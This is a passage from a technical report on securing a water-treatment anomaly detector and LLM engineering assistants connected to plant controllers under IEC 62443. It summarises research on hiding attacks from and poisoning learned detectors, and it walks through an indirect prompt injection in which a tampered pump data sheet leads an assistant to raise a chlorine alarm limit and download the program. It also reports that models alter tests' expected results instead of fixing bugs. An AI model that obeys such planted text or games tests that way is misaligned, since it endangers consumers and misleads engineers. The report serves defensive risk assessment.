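Deleting the readings does not remove their influence from the weights, which other customers go on using. To remove it, the supplier would have to retrain the model without them and requalify it at every site. Deletion can also hinder a security investigation, because investigators who later suspect poisoning will need the original data to trace it to particular sites. Before the bottler connects its first generator, it should agree with the supplier on how long the supplier keeps the readings and who may see them.

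## A learned anomaly detector in a water plant under IEC 62443-3-2 and 3-3

The bottling plant's anomaly detector monitors the water treatment room for signs of attack. If it fails, the pumps keep running, but an attack on the tanks or the chlorine dosing can continue without an alarm. Its input comes from the whole water system, so certifying the component and choosing a careful supplier solve only part of the problem. The rest falls under Part 3-2 on risk assessment, Part 3-3 on system security requirements and Part 2-1 on the plant operator's duties.

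### From sensor readings to an alarm

Plants have months of normal data and hardly any recordings of attacks, so many detectors train on normal operation only. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, describe a common design built around an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own input. The network receives the current readings, sometimes with a few earlier ones, and outputs an estimate of each. As training adjusts the weights to bring the estimates close to the readings, the network learns relationships, such as that a tank's level rises when its inlet valve is open and its outlet pump is off. Readings that break these relationships produce larger estimation errors.

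For n readings x₁ to xₙ and their estimates y₁ to yₙ, the detector calculates the mean squared error:

error = ((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²) / n

The detector raises an alarm when the error, usually averaged over a short window, exceeds a threshold. Erba and colleagues studied a detector whose threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the errors on its training data.

Suppose a detector monitors four readings, each scaled from 0 to 1, and its estimates are normally off by 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02. The mean squared error is 0.00045, below the alarm threshold of 0.002. If an attacker falsifies the tank level so that it differs from the estimate by 0.2, the mean squared error rises to about 0.010 and the alarm sounds. With 82 readings, the same false level adds only about 0.0005. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) avoids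 this dilution by using the largest single error and raising an alarm only if that error stays above the threshold for a whole window.

Most of the evidence comes from two testbeds at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. SWaT is a small working treatment plant with six stages and 51 sensors and actuators. Its best-known dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. WADI is a water distribution network, and its dataset covers 14 days of normal operation and two days with 15 attacks.

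### False alarms at one decision a second

A detector that makes one decision per second will make 86,400 in a day. If it wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of normal readings, the plant gets about 86 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, an operator would need more than 14 hours to check them.

Published detectors often have higher rates. The one that Erba and colleagues tested on WADI had a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 864 false alarms a day. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) reports a high F1 score of 0.983 on SWaT, but its detector raised 342 false alarms on 16,496 normal sequences, which would be about 1,790 a day at one decision a second.

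The F1 score doesn't show this because attacks make up about 12% of the SWaT test data. On that data, a detector that catches 70% of attack readings and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce alarms that are genuine about 99% of the time. In a plant with one ten-minute attack a year, the same detector would raise about 420 genuine alarms and 31,500 false ones, so only 1.3% would be genuine.

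False alarms come in clusters, and an operator can treat a cluster as one event. Erba and colleagues ran their detector live on WADI for seven hours without an attack. With the error averaged over five minutes, it raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. That is about seven events a day, which a small team could investigate. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of separate false events per week on the plant's own data. Scoring methods also vary. *SRLR* (2025) reports both ordinary scores and "point-adjusted" scores, which count a whole attack as detected if the detector flags any moment of it.

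Staff who receive too many false alarms will want to raise the threshold. As the poisoning experiments show, this also helps an attacker.

### Hiding an attack from the detector

Erba and colleagues assumed that an attacker was already disturbing the physical process and could alter some of the readings sent from the PLCs to the SCADA system. They compared three ways the attacker could make the disturbed process look normal. The first is a replay attack, in which the attacker sends readings recorded on an earlier day. In the second, the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and searches for values that lower its error. In the third, the attacker doesn't know the detector's design and trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted traffic to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

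The table shows recall, which here means the share of attack readings that the detector still flagged. BATADAL is a simulated city water network with 43 sensors.

| What the attacker did | WADI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Replayed all readings | 0.07 | 0 |
| Optimised all readings with full knowledge | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Used a separate autoencoder on all readings | 0.31 | 0.14 |
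| Replayed the readings of one PLC | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Optimised the readings of one PLC | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Used a separate autoencoder on one PLC's readings | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Replay works well only for an attacker who controls nearly all the sensors. In another BATADAL test, where the attacker chose which sensors to falsify, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 made the detector more likely to raise an alarm, because the old readings contradicted the current ones. By contrast, the optimising attacker reduced recall to 0.12 on WADI by falsifying only four of 82 sensors.

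The attacks also worked in real time on the live testbed. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when the attacker did not try to hide them, but none when the attacker used either the full-knowledge method or the separate autoencoder with access to all the readings. The autoencoder computed a set of false readings in about five milliseconds, well within the testbed's ten-second sampling interval.

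### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Processes drift as equipment ages, so operators may retrain a detector regularly on recent data. Kravchik and colleagues studied an attacker who controls one of the sensors supplying that data and knows the detector completely, but cannot send one value to the PLC and another to the detector. Only readings that raise no alarm enter the training data, so the attacker has to shift the sensor's readings gradually towards the planned false value.

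Kravchik and colleagues simulated seven SWaT attacks that falsify a tank's level reading to make the tank overflow or run dry. Before poisoning, the false readings would have raised an alarm. When the detector processed only two time steps at once, the simpler of two poisoning methods hid all seven attacks, using between one and 11 poisoned samples for each. With 30 time steps, it hid six of the seven and needed between five and 39 samples. Each sample is a long stretch of readings, and in many cases there was more poisoned data than original training data. The researchers regard this as some natural protection, because during a long campaign staff have time to notice the poisoning and the process may change.

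Lowering the threshold made poisoning harder, and a threshold of 0.05, a quarter of the default, still caused no false alarms on SWaT. A noisier plant might need a higher threshold. Longer sequences also made poisoning harder but slightly reduced accuracy. Running two detectors with different sequence lengths also helped, at least on artificial data. In one test, either detector alone accepted the attack after at most eight poisoned samples, but the pair accepted it only after 62.

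### Newer detectors and defences

Accuracy on clean data has improved since then. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports F1 scores between 0.926 and 0.975 on SWaT for five types of model. Those tests did not include attacks on the detector, and studies that did found much the same weaknesses as before.

*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (Xaviar and Ardakanian, 2025) tests an attack on graph neural networks, which estimate each sensor's reading partly from those of related sensors. It assumes that the plant has fully protected the sensor of interest but that the attacker can alter five others, each by at most a tenth of its scaled range. The attack reduced one detector's F1 score from 0.85 to 0.38 on SWaT and from 0.79 to 0.45 on WADI. A more recent detector scored higher but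 still fell from 0.88 to 0.44 on SWaT and from 0.90 to 0.56 on WADI. The attacker needs a lot of access, including the graph of related sensors, the ability to query the detector and a view of all the readings.

Training data can also be corrupted by accident. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on SWaT data that wrongly included attack readings as normal, as might happen if someone exports the wrong dates from the historian. Adding attack readings equal to 1% of the training data reduced the F1 score of the best detector, an autoencoder for sequences, from 0.88 to 0.44. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler statistical method, scored 0.81 on clean data and never lost more than 0.045, even at 10% contamination. A plant with a poorly kept archive may therefore be better off with PCA,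 although it ranks only sixth or seventh on clean data. But Ozbek and colleagues did not select the attack readings to do the most damage, and they cite earlier work in which deliberate poisoning did distort PCA-based detectors.

The evidence for defences is mixed. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, added altered attack readings to the training data and report 95% accuracy on SWaT's attack dataset. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 88% on the same data. The altered readings also came from that dataset, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector would handle unfamiliar attacks. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) reports a simulation in which a statistical detector called PASAD caught a covert attack soon after it began,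 while a standard cumulative-sum test took much longer.

The most promising defence uses physics. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) considers several water plants that train a shared detector. Each plant trains on its own readings and sends only the resulting changes to the model, so a compromised plant can include recorded attacks in its data as normal operation and teach the shared detector to ignore them.

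The defence extracts simple rules from clean data. A running pump should produce roughly its usual flow, and the change in a tank's level should match the water flowing in and out. The defence refuses a plant's training batch if more than 1% of its rows break a rule. In the tests, no more than 0.51% of an honest plant's rows did.

With three of ten plants compromised, replayed attacks lowered recall on the targeted attacks by 11.7 points when the plants' changes were combined by ordinary averaging. The rules removed 78% of the damage across five ways of combining the changes, even though the attackers knew the rules and adjusted their data to satisfy them. Some of these adjustments were crude. In one batch, a flow meter read −62 cubic metres an hour, which a simple range check would have caught.

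The rules cover only what the plant measures. On SWaT, nine rules could recognise 20 of the 35 recorded attack periods. That figure may be optimistic, because Nijsse and colleagues had loosened their settings after an earlier set of five rules missed a ten-hour attack. On WADI, where nobody meters consumer demand, seven rules recognised only three of 14 attack periods.

### The Part 3-2 assessment, step by step

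Suppose the bottler's water comes from a well a few kilometres away, where sensors report by radio. The plant treats the water, stores it in a tank and sends it to the filling line. The detector receives readings from all these places. An assessment under Part 3-2 might go as follows.

1. Identify the system under consideration. The drawing should include the historian, the training server and the archive of past readings, because someone who can change any of them can change the detector.
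2. Estimate the initial risk, assuming the worst case. Too much chlorine could harm consumers, and an overflowing tank would stop production.
3. Divide the system into zones and conduits, as in the table below.
4. Compare the initial risk with what the bottler will tolerate. Harm to consumers exceeds it, so a detailed assessment follows.
5. Assess threats, vulnerabilities, consequences and likelihood for each zone and conduit, set the target levels, and then work out how much risk remains after existing countermeasures.
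6. Document the resulting requirements, assumptions and constraints.
7. Get the approval of the managers responsible for the safety and reliability of the process.

| Zone | Contents | Target level |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Flow and level sensors with a radio link | SL 1 |
| Treatment | PLC, pumps and chlorine dosing | SL 3 |
| Storage | PLC, tank sensors and valves | SL 2 |
| Monitoring | Historian, training server and detector | SL 3 |

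ISAGCA's *ISA/IEC 62443 and Risk Assessment*, a guest article mostly about using chatbots for risk assessments, advises organisations to add the risks of AI products, including poisoning, to their risk lists. This covers the detector only as a source of risk, but in step 5 it also counts as an existing countermeasure, and its benefit is easy to overstate.

Suppose the bottler expects a harmful manipulation of the tank once in 20 years without a detector. If the detector stops 68% of such manipulations, one would succeed about once in 62 years. If the attacker conceals the manipulation and the detector stops only 12%, one would succeed about once in 23 years. These figures are rough because Erba and colleagues measured the share of readings rather than the share of attacks. The assessment should use the lower benefit for any threat in which the attacker can also change readings.

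### A permitted reading can still be false

The well has a target of only SL 1 because losing it for a day does little harm. But its readings also enter a detector that is supposed to protect the chlorine dosing, where the target is SL 3, so the small harm from losing the well is not enough to justify SL 1.

Suppose an intruder in the treatment zone changes the dosing while an accomplice falsifies readings at the well. The false readings come from the correct radio gateway, in the correct format and at the usual times. The conduit's rules cover who may communicate and how, so it passes the readings on, as would a one-way gateway. The detector combines them with genuine readings from the other zones and may raise no alarm. Although every conduit works as intended, the alarm for the best-protected zone now depends on readings from the worst-protected one.

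In one example from the SWaT testbed, Xaviar and Ardakanian changed the detector's result for a tank in the first stage by altering a flow sensor and a chemical analyser in the second. If the plant had made each stage a separate zone, securing only the tank's zone would not have protected its alarm.

The chance of a compromise somewhere in the plant also grows with the number of zones. If the yearly chance of a compromise is 1% for each of the treatment, storage and monitoring zones and 10% for the well, and the events are independent, the chance that at least one zone is compromised is 1 − 0.99³ × 0.9, or about 12.7%. Most of that comes from the well. Each compromise gives an attacker an opportunity to try to defeat the detector, though not every one would succeed.

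Giving each zone its own detector would remedy this, but it would lose the comparison between zones that exposes an attacker who controls only one of them, as the failed replay attacks on BATADAL show. The bottler could instead keep the combined detector, add one for the treatment zone alone, and act on an alarm from either. It could also test the combined detector by falsifying the well's readings in recordings of simulated attacks. If the alarms disappear, either the well's sensors need the same integrity target as the zone they help protect, or the detector should not use their readings.

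Part 3-2 allows such an analysis, since the detailed assessment can consider any threat. But the assessment usually starts from the harm that a compromise could do in or through a zone, and an assessor who follows only the network drawing could easily miss a dependence inside the model.

### System requirements for integrity and monitoring

Part 3-3's system requirements (SRs) resemble the component requirements for the camera, but they apply to the whole installation. Six are directly relevant to the detector.

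| Requirement | Use for the detector | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| SR 3.1, communication integrity | Protects readings on their way to the detector | False readings from a compromised sensor or PLC |
| SR 3.3, verification of security functions | Supports tests of the detector with recorded attacks | The choice of attacks and the pass mark |
| SR 3.4, software and information integrity | Reveals changes to the model, threshold or archive | Attack data that someone archived as normal |
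| SR 3.5, input validation | Rejects impossible readings | False readings within the normal range |
| SR 5.2, zone boundary protection | Blocks traffic that the plant has not approved | False readings in approved traffic |
| SR 6.2, continuous monitoring | Gives the detector a formal role | How much it must detect |

SR 3.1 is the most useful requirement against concealment. The attacker in the experiments by Erba and colleagues changed readings between the PLC and the SCADA system, and cryptographic protection of that link would stop someone who has only tapped the cable. Part 3-3 requires such protection only at SL 3 and above, so the well at SL 1 and the storage zone at SL 2 could both meet their targets without it. The protection would not stop the attacker Kravchik and colleagues describe, because a malicious sensor produces the false value before it is signed.

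The rules that Nijsse and colleagues extract would make SR 3.5 more useful. A conventional check might accept any tank level between 0 and 4 metres. A stronger one would also reject a level that falls while the flow meters show more water entering than leaving. Part 3-3 doesn't require this, but a buyer could specify it. An engineer can understand and test such a rule without knowing about neural networks.

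A supplier of anomaly detectors is most likely to quote SR 6.2, which applies from SL 2. It concerns the ability to monitor security mechanisms continuously and to detect and report breaches in good time. It sets no minimum detection rate or limit on false alarms, so detectors with recalls of 0.68 and 0.12 could both support the same claim of compliance.

Xaviar and Ardakanian's attack can trigger false alarms as well as suppress real ones. If an alarm automatically closed the well's valve, an attacker could stop production with a few false readings. Under Part 3-3, security measures must not harm essential functions, which is a good reason to send the alarm to a person unless a separate, simpler check confirms it.

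### The asset owner's programme under Part 2-1

Under IEC 62443-2-1, the asset owner is responsible for organising work such as retraining the detector, investigating its alarms and deciding when its threshold may change. The 2024 edition groups its requirements into eight elements: organisational measures, configuration management, network security, component security, data protection, user access, event and incident management, and system integrity and availability. None of these is specific to learned models, but several fit the detector well.

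Under configuration management, the bottler should record the model's version, its threshold and the dates of its training data. A change to any of them then needs approval, like a change to a PLC program, because staff under pressure from false alarms may raise the threshold without regarding it as a security decision. Data protection should cover the archive, which needs a record of who labelled each period as normal.

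Automatic retraining is a particular concern. Nijsse and colleagues cite a report by the security company Dragos that ransomware groups spent an average of 42 days inside industrial networks. If the bottler retrains every month, an intruder who stays that long will be present for at least one retraining. Ransomware groups have little reason to poison a detector, but the figure suggests how long intruders can go unnoticed.

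As with the generator model, the bottler can run the old, approved version beside the new one, and someone should examine every case where they disagree. The bottler should also test each new model against specific attacks. In the experiments by Nijsse and colleagues, poisoning did not lower the overall F1 score because the targeted attacks made up so little of the test data, so a bottler who monitored only F1 would have approved the poisoned model. Few plants have recordings of real attacks, but a plant without them can apply known attack patterns to normal recordings, as Kravchik and colleagues did.

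Event management depends mostly on people, so the bottler has to decide who responds at night, what that person checks first and when to switch to manual control. A useful first check is to read the water level at the tank, because a false reading on the network can't change the level there.

### Do AI-assisted attackers weaken security levels?

The upper security levels, SL 3 and SL 4, are meant to protect against attackers who know industrial control systems. If an AI model can explain an unfamiliar protocol or write a working attack program, a person with few resources and no industrial experience may be able to carry out attacks that the scale associates only with specialists.

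Official warnings suggest that attackers are already using this help. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a clear increase since September in attacks that combine automated tools with cheap AI models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency added that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. On 5 December, the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*.

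If that is right, a wider range of people might now attempt a sophisticated attack, which affects the choice of target level but does not weaken the requirements at each level. A signature that resisted forgery last year still does, whoever tries to forge it. But a bottler that chose SL 2 because it expected no specialist to attack a soft-drink plant should reconsider, since the attack may no longer require a specialist.

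When attackers can repeat attempts with little effort, the risk rises even if no single attempt becomes more likely to succeed. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, two attempts a year give a 2% chance of at least one success, and twenty give an 18% chance. The likelihood estimates in Part 3-2 can reflect this change if the owner repeats the assessment, so the weaker point is an old target security level that nobody has reviewed.

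Computing power was never much of an obstacle to attacking the detector itself. In 2019, Erba and colleagues trained the autoencoder for their WADI attack in about eight minutes on a laptop. Access to the plant's traffic and knowledge of both machine learning and water systems were harder to obtain. AI assistance could supply much of the knowledge, but the attacker still needs access, so conventional protection of networks and sensors remains the best defence.

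### The record of real incidents

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker deliberately evading or poisoning a learned model in a working industrial plant. The closest evidence is the live experiment researchers ran on the WADI testbed.

Real attackers have used simpler methods. Vardhan and colleagues group the routes into and through industrial networks into eleven families, including phishing, insecure remote access, weak passwords and unsigned firmware. None of the eleven is an attack on a learned model. Nijsse and colleagues note that attackers exploited Unitronics PLCs at US municipal water authorities in late 2023. Those attackers did not have to deceive a detector. Stuxnet used the same idea as concealment when it falsified the sensor readings that operators received while it damaged centrifuges, but it targeted people and conventional monitoring.

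The lack of cases is a good reason for a small plant to fix its passwords before it worries about poisoning. The lack is weaker evidence that such attacks never happen, because a successful one raises no alarm and looks like an ordinary fault or an inaccurate model. Vardhan and colleagues note that PLCs often log little, so investigators are left with network captures and SCADA records. A concealment attack falsifies those records. To detect one afterwards, the bottler would need readings that never crossed the network, such as those from a data logger with its own sensor in the tank.

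## A language-model assistant connected to plant controllers

The bottling plant's camera produces a verdict, its maintenance program a score, and its anomaly detector an alarm. The engineers' assistant produces text, and engineering software can now run some of that text as commands. A wrong answer can mislead an engineer, who may still notice the error, but an assistant that can edit a controller's program and load it can change the chlorine dose without further human action.

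### What shipped assistants can read and change

CODESYS makes software for programming PLCs. In April 2026 it released an add-on that connects this software to a language model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for letting a model call functions, known as tools, in other programs. The engineer types a request, the model picks a tool and fills in its parameters, and the add-on runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next one. In an example from CODESYS's white paper on the release, *AI Meets IEC 61131-3*, an engineer asks for a simple on-off control block. The model looks through the project, writes the block, inserts it into the main program, then runs the compiler and corrects any errors until the code compiles.

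The April release could edit a project but not operate a controller. Version 1.2, which CODESYS's *Releases & Updates* (2026) dates to 19 November 2026, can log in to a controller, download a program, start and stop it, and read, write or force its variables. Forcing holds a variable at a chosen value regardless of what the program calculates. CODESYS's *MCP Tools and Resources* lists every tool and its effect. Running a single program cycle may move a machine, a forced value remains after the session ends, and one type of reset deletes the program from the controller.

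Siemens sells a similar product, the Eigen Engineering Agent, for its TIA Portal engineering software. Motion and Mechatronics' *Siemens Launches the Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) gives its general release date as 20 April 2026. According to Siemens Xcelerator Community's *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026), the agent reads the customer's project, splits complex tasks into steps and checks its own output before handing it over.

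| Product | What it can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| CODESYS add-on, version 1.2 | Code, libraries, device settings, compiler errors, live values | Code, device settings, live values, whether the controller runs |
| Siemens agent | Code, data types, operator screens, drive settings, electrical design files | Code, screen scripts, drive settings, hardware and network configuration |
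| WAGO PLC Agent | Project structure, error messages, list of libraries | Nothing directly |
| Ignition MCP module | Whatever the plant's own tools return | Whatever the plant's own tools allow |

The capabilities described in Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent* all concern the engineering project, and none of them starts or stops a controller. WAGO's product is more limited. Its manual (WAGO, 2026) describes a chat window inside CODESYS that evaluates source code only if the user pastes it in. The user copies any answer into the program by hand, and WAGO advises testing it first.

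Inductive Automation's *MCP Module Early Access* explains that the module for Ignition, a SCADA platform, contains no tools, so engineers write their own scripts and choose which ones a model may call. The sample configuration uses a wildcard that exposes every tool in a project. Inductive Automation offers a list of named tools as an alternative, mainly to avoid cluttering the model's input. The list is also safer, because the wildcard would expose any script added later, including one that opens a valve.

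### From a data sheet to a controller

Suppose the bottler buys a new chlorine dosing pump, and an attacker has altered the pump's electronic data sheet at the supplier. The attacker has added an instruction to the technical notes, in type too small to notice, to double the high-chlorine alarm limit for this pump model. An indirect prompt injection could then proceed as follows.

1. The data sheet enters the plant through the file transfer that the bottler approved for supplier documents.
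2. An engineer logs in to the engineering workstation and asks the assistant to adapt the dosing program to the new pump.
3. The model receives the request and the data sheet together as text. Nothing in that text reliably separates the engineer's instructions from the supplier's, and the model follows both.
4. The assistant edits the program, including the alarm limit, and compiles it without errors.
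5. It downloads the program to the PLC over the engineer's authenticated connection.

The attacker never had an account at the plant or a connection to it. The operators would not notice anything until the chlorine level rose, and the alarm would sound too late.

Several products make the third step easy. Siemens advertises that its agent reads electrical design files in common formats and adds the devices in them to the project. This saves retyping but also exposes the agent to files that other firms wrote. CODESYS points out that a model can use several MCP servers at once, for example the engineering software and a file server. An engineer who connects both gives the model access to the supplier's documents and the controller's tools in the same conversation.

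Attackers can reach an assistant through logs as well as documents. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) examines models that help security staff read logs, where an attacker can write part of the log by sending a request that the system records. It tested GPT-4o mini on 200 logs per condition and found summaries substantially more vulnerable than classification or recommended responses. Plant assistants will read similar text. Beckhoff's *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations*, for instance, evaluates alarms and helps technicians diagnose faults, and an alarm can contain a device name or comment that somebody else typed.

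### Which IEC 62443 controls help

The attack on the dosing program satisfies most of the system requirements in Part 3-3 that a plant would expect to stop it.

| Requirement | Why it does not stop the attack |
|---|---|
| SR 1.1, authentication of people | The engineer logged in with a valid password |
| SR 2.1, authorisation | The engineer may edit and download programs |
| SR 3.1, communication integrity | The PLC receives exactly what the workstation sent |
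| SR 3.2, protection from malicious code | The data sheet contains a sentence, not a program |
| SR 4.1, confidentiality | Encryption carries a harmful download as safely as a good one |
| SR 5.2, zone boundary protection | The plant approved both the file transfer and the engineering connection |

All six work as designed. They establish who is acting and whether that person is authorized, but the harmful decision came from a sentence in a document, written by someone who is not a user of the system.

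Other requirements limit the damage, though the more useful ones apply only at higher security levels.

| Control | Applies from | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Identity for software (SR 1.2) | SL 2; a unique identity from SL 3 | The PLC can distinguish the assistant from the engineer |
| Permissions for software (enhancement to SR 2.1) | SL 2 | The assistant may read the dosing program but not download it |
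| Dual approval (enhancement to SR 2.1) | SL 4 | A second person must agree to the download |
| Audit records (SR 2.8) | SL 1; a central record from SL 3 | Investigators can see what changed and when |
| Network segmentation (SR 5.1) | SL 1 | The assistant's computer has no route to the dosing PLC |

A separate identity for the assistant comes first because the other measures depend on it. If the assistant uses the engineer's login, the PLC can't give it fewer rights than the engineer, and the audit record attributes its actions to the engineer. CODESYS recommends creating a controller user with only the rights intended for the AI and logging in to the device as that user. This works only if engineers remember to switch users, and an engineer already logged in with a full account will be tempted to keep using it.

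Rights on the workstation need the same care, because restricting the AI program's Windows account does not restrict what its tools can do. An earlier version of the add-on failed to connect if CODESYS ran with administrator rights and the AI program did not. Version 1.1 fixed this, so an AI program with ordinary rights can now use the tools of a CODESYS session that has administrator rights.

CODESYS also has a Confirmed Online Mode, which blocks six of the tools, including those that start, stop and reset the program or force its variables. The published list of blocked tools omits the one that logs in and downloads changed code, which is required for the attack on the dosing program. A plant should test whether the mode blocks that tool before relying on it, and should deny downloads through the controller's user management either way. File access is stricter by default, since the project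 tools can't open anything until the user approves a folder.

Dual approval in Part 3-3 is meant for actions that could seriously affect the process, but not for those that need an immediate response, such as an emergency stop. The treatment zone's target is SL 3, so the standard would not require dual approval for the chlorine program. The bottler could still add it, and a change to an alarm limit can nearly always wait for a second engineer.

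### The same case under CSF 2.0

CSF 2.0 fits this product better than it fits the camera because its access outcomes cover more than people. PR.AA-01 covers identities for users, services and hardware, and an assistant is a service. PR.AA-05 includes both least privilege and separation of duties. NIST's planned overlays for AI agents may add detail, but the bottler can write a usable Target Profile without them.

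| Subcategory | Target for the assistant |
|---|---|
| PR.AA-01, identities | Its own account on each controller, with a named owner |
| PR.AA-05, permissions | Read access to live values; no downloads or forcing |
| PR.PS-04, logs | A record of every tool call and of the documents in the conversation |
| DE.CM-09, monitoring hardware and software | An alert whenever the assistant's account tries to write to a controller |
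| DE.AE-03, combining information | Someone compares the engineer's request with the changes that followed |
| RS.AN-03, root cause | Investigators can find the document that contained the instruction |
| RS.MI-01, containment | Staff disable the account, remove forced values and reload an approved program |

The log entry matters most for an investigation. A controller's log shows that an authorised user downloaded a program at 14:10, and a version-control system such as Git shows which lines changed. Neither shows that the reason for the change was a sentence on page 9 of a data sheet. The plant also needs a record of the conversation with the assistant, and may have to ask the supplier of the AI program whether it keeps one. Isoketo (2026) states in the Siemens presentation *Engineering Copilot TIA* that Siemens does not retain customers' input in the cloud. This protects confidential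 projects, but the plant must then preserve the evidence itself.

Forced values remain active on the controller after the assistant is closed, so a technician has to list and remove them there to contain the incident. Other engineers may have given the same data sheet to their own assistants, and the plant should search for those cases before it declares the incident over.

### Injection experiments

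Nobody appears to have published a test of prompt injection against an assistant with write access to a working controller. The closest industrial experiment is *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, in which Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) gave five models six routine document tasks, such as turning maintenance notes into work orders and extracting terms from a supplier's offer. They wrote realistic source documents and added malicious instructions, either at a random place in the document or at the end of the prompt. The instructions told the model to override its task, leave something out, falsify a fact, break the required format or leak information.

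Of 3,000 attempts, 65.1% succeeded. Instructions inside the document, as in the altered data sheet, succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for those at the end of the prompt. The choice of model made the biggest difference. Attempts succeeded in 84% to 90% of trials against three small open models, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

Falsification was the most successful attack in every task, and its success rate reached 97% for maintenance work orders. Claude Sonnet never obeyed an instruction to override its task, but falsification succeeded in 45% of its trials and in all of GPT-4o's. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction looks like an ordinary request, since people tell models that a number is wrong and needs changing. The sentence about the alarm limit is an attack of this kind. The resulting advice is to check important facts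 against a second source. This would have worked in the treatment room, where the old program and the pump's printed manual both contain evidence about the right limit.

Most of the models are small or old, so the overall rate is a poor guide to current products. Small models may still matter to plants, because CODESYS and Intel are developing models that run on a company's own computers to keep confidential code on site. If these are much smaller than the leading cloud models, plants that use them could be less resistant to injection.

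The 45% figure may be too high because of how the outputs were scored. Watson and colleagues searched each output for text that would show the attack had worked, but a simple text search could count a warning as a success if it repeats the false price. In one output, for example, Claude Sonnet reported an attempt to change a price to 0.01 dollars and kept the real price.

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) shows how large this kind of error can be. It scored the same recordings of agents in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when every use of the attacker's chosen tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when the agent also had to use the attacker's parameters. One model had resisted every attack despite a reported attack success rate of 62.8%. A buyer who sees an injection success rate in a brochure, high or low, should ask what counted as a success.

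The largest recent test comes from outside industry. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. An attempt counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Participants could see the whole conversation, which someone forging supplier content normally can't. But if each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

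Two other studies are closer to plant work. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether an agent for computer networks will run a command when the only permission for it appears in an untrusted ticket, log or runbook. An industrial equivalent would be a maintenance ticket with a note that the shift manager has already approved a download. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), attacks on a simulated team of robots showed that harmful actions could spread from the attacked robot to its teammates. Giving each robot a separate call to the language model reduced the spread, but a crafted prompt still got through via their shared memory.

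Of the defences, filters have the most encouraging test results. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) placed one filter on what an agent sends to its tools and another on what the tools return. Together they stopped every attack in four public collections, and the agents remained useful. However, the paper also reports that those attacks are weak and that the scoring has bugs, and it proposes a tougher set that adapts to the defence. A filter that looks for suspicious commands may also have trouble detecting an alarm limit that is plausible but false, because nothing else about the text is suspicious.

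### Controller code that compiles and misbehaves

An assistant can also damage a process even when nobody is attacking the system. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, asked eight models to write PLC programs for 301 tasks in Structured Text, a standard language for controllers. They ran each program and a reference program on the same inputs and compared every output after each controller scan cycle. Across four ways of using the models, 84.0% of the programs compiled but only 72.1% behaved correctly.

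Longer programs did much worse. These are the results when the models wrote the code directly, without extra repair or testing:

| Lines in the reference program | Compiled | Behaved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 90.8% | 87.2% |
| 21 to 40 | 88.6% | 80.4% |
| 41 to 80 | 72.9% | 54.6% |
| More than 80 | 72.7% | 48.6% |

One of the faulty programs was a shift register, a row of stored bits that all move one place at a time. A bottling line can use one to remember which bottles between the camera and the air jet are chipped. GPT-4o's program moved the bits in the wrong order, so each new value overwrote the whole row. When all four places held a 1 and a 0 arrived, the row should have become 0111 but became 0000. On the bottling line, three chipped bottles would have lost their marks and gone on to the customer. The program compiled and ran to the end, and its final outputs were correct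 because a later reset hid the mistake.

Ordinary tests miss many such faults. Of 157 programs that behaved incorrectly, checking only the final outputs missed 98, and checking at every fifth scan missed 34. Chen and colleagues also built a system that writes several versions of a program, repairs compiler errors and selects one version using tests that a model wrote beforehand. It raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%. Another approach adds formal verification, which mathematically checks a program against stated properties. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) reviews work in which this raised the rate of successful generation from 50% to 72%.

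In its own trials, CODESYS found that models repeatedly copied the same control logic into several programs, buried settings deep in the code, and guessed the parameters of library functions. A wrong guess can still compile if the data types match. CODESYS also warns that models tend to change a test's expected result rather than fix the bug, which is a good reason to keep acceptance tests in a folder the assistant can't write to.

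These studies measure whether code works as intended and provide much less evidence about whether it resists attack. If the reference program accepts a dangerous setpoint from anyone on the network, a program can match it in every test and have the same vulnerability.

### Approval, or no write access?

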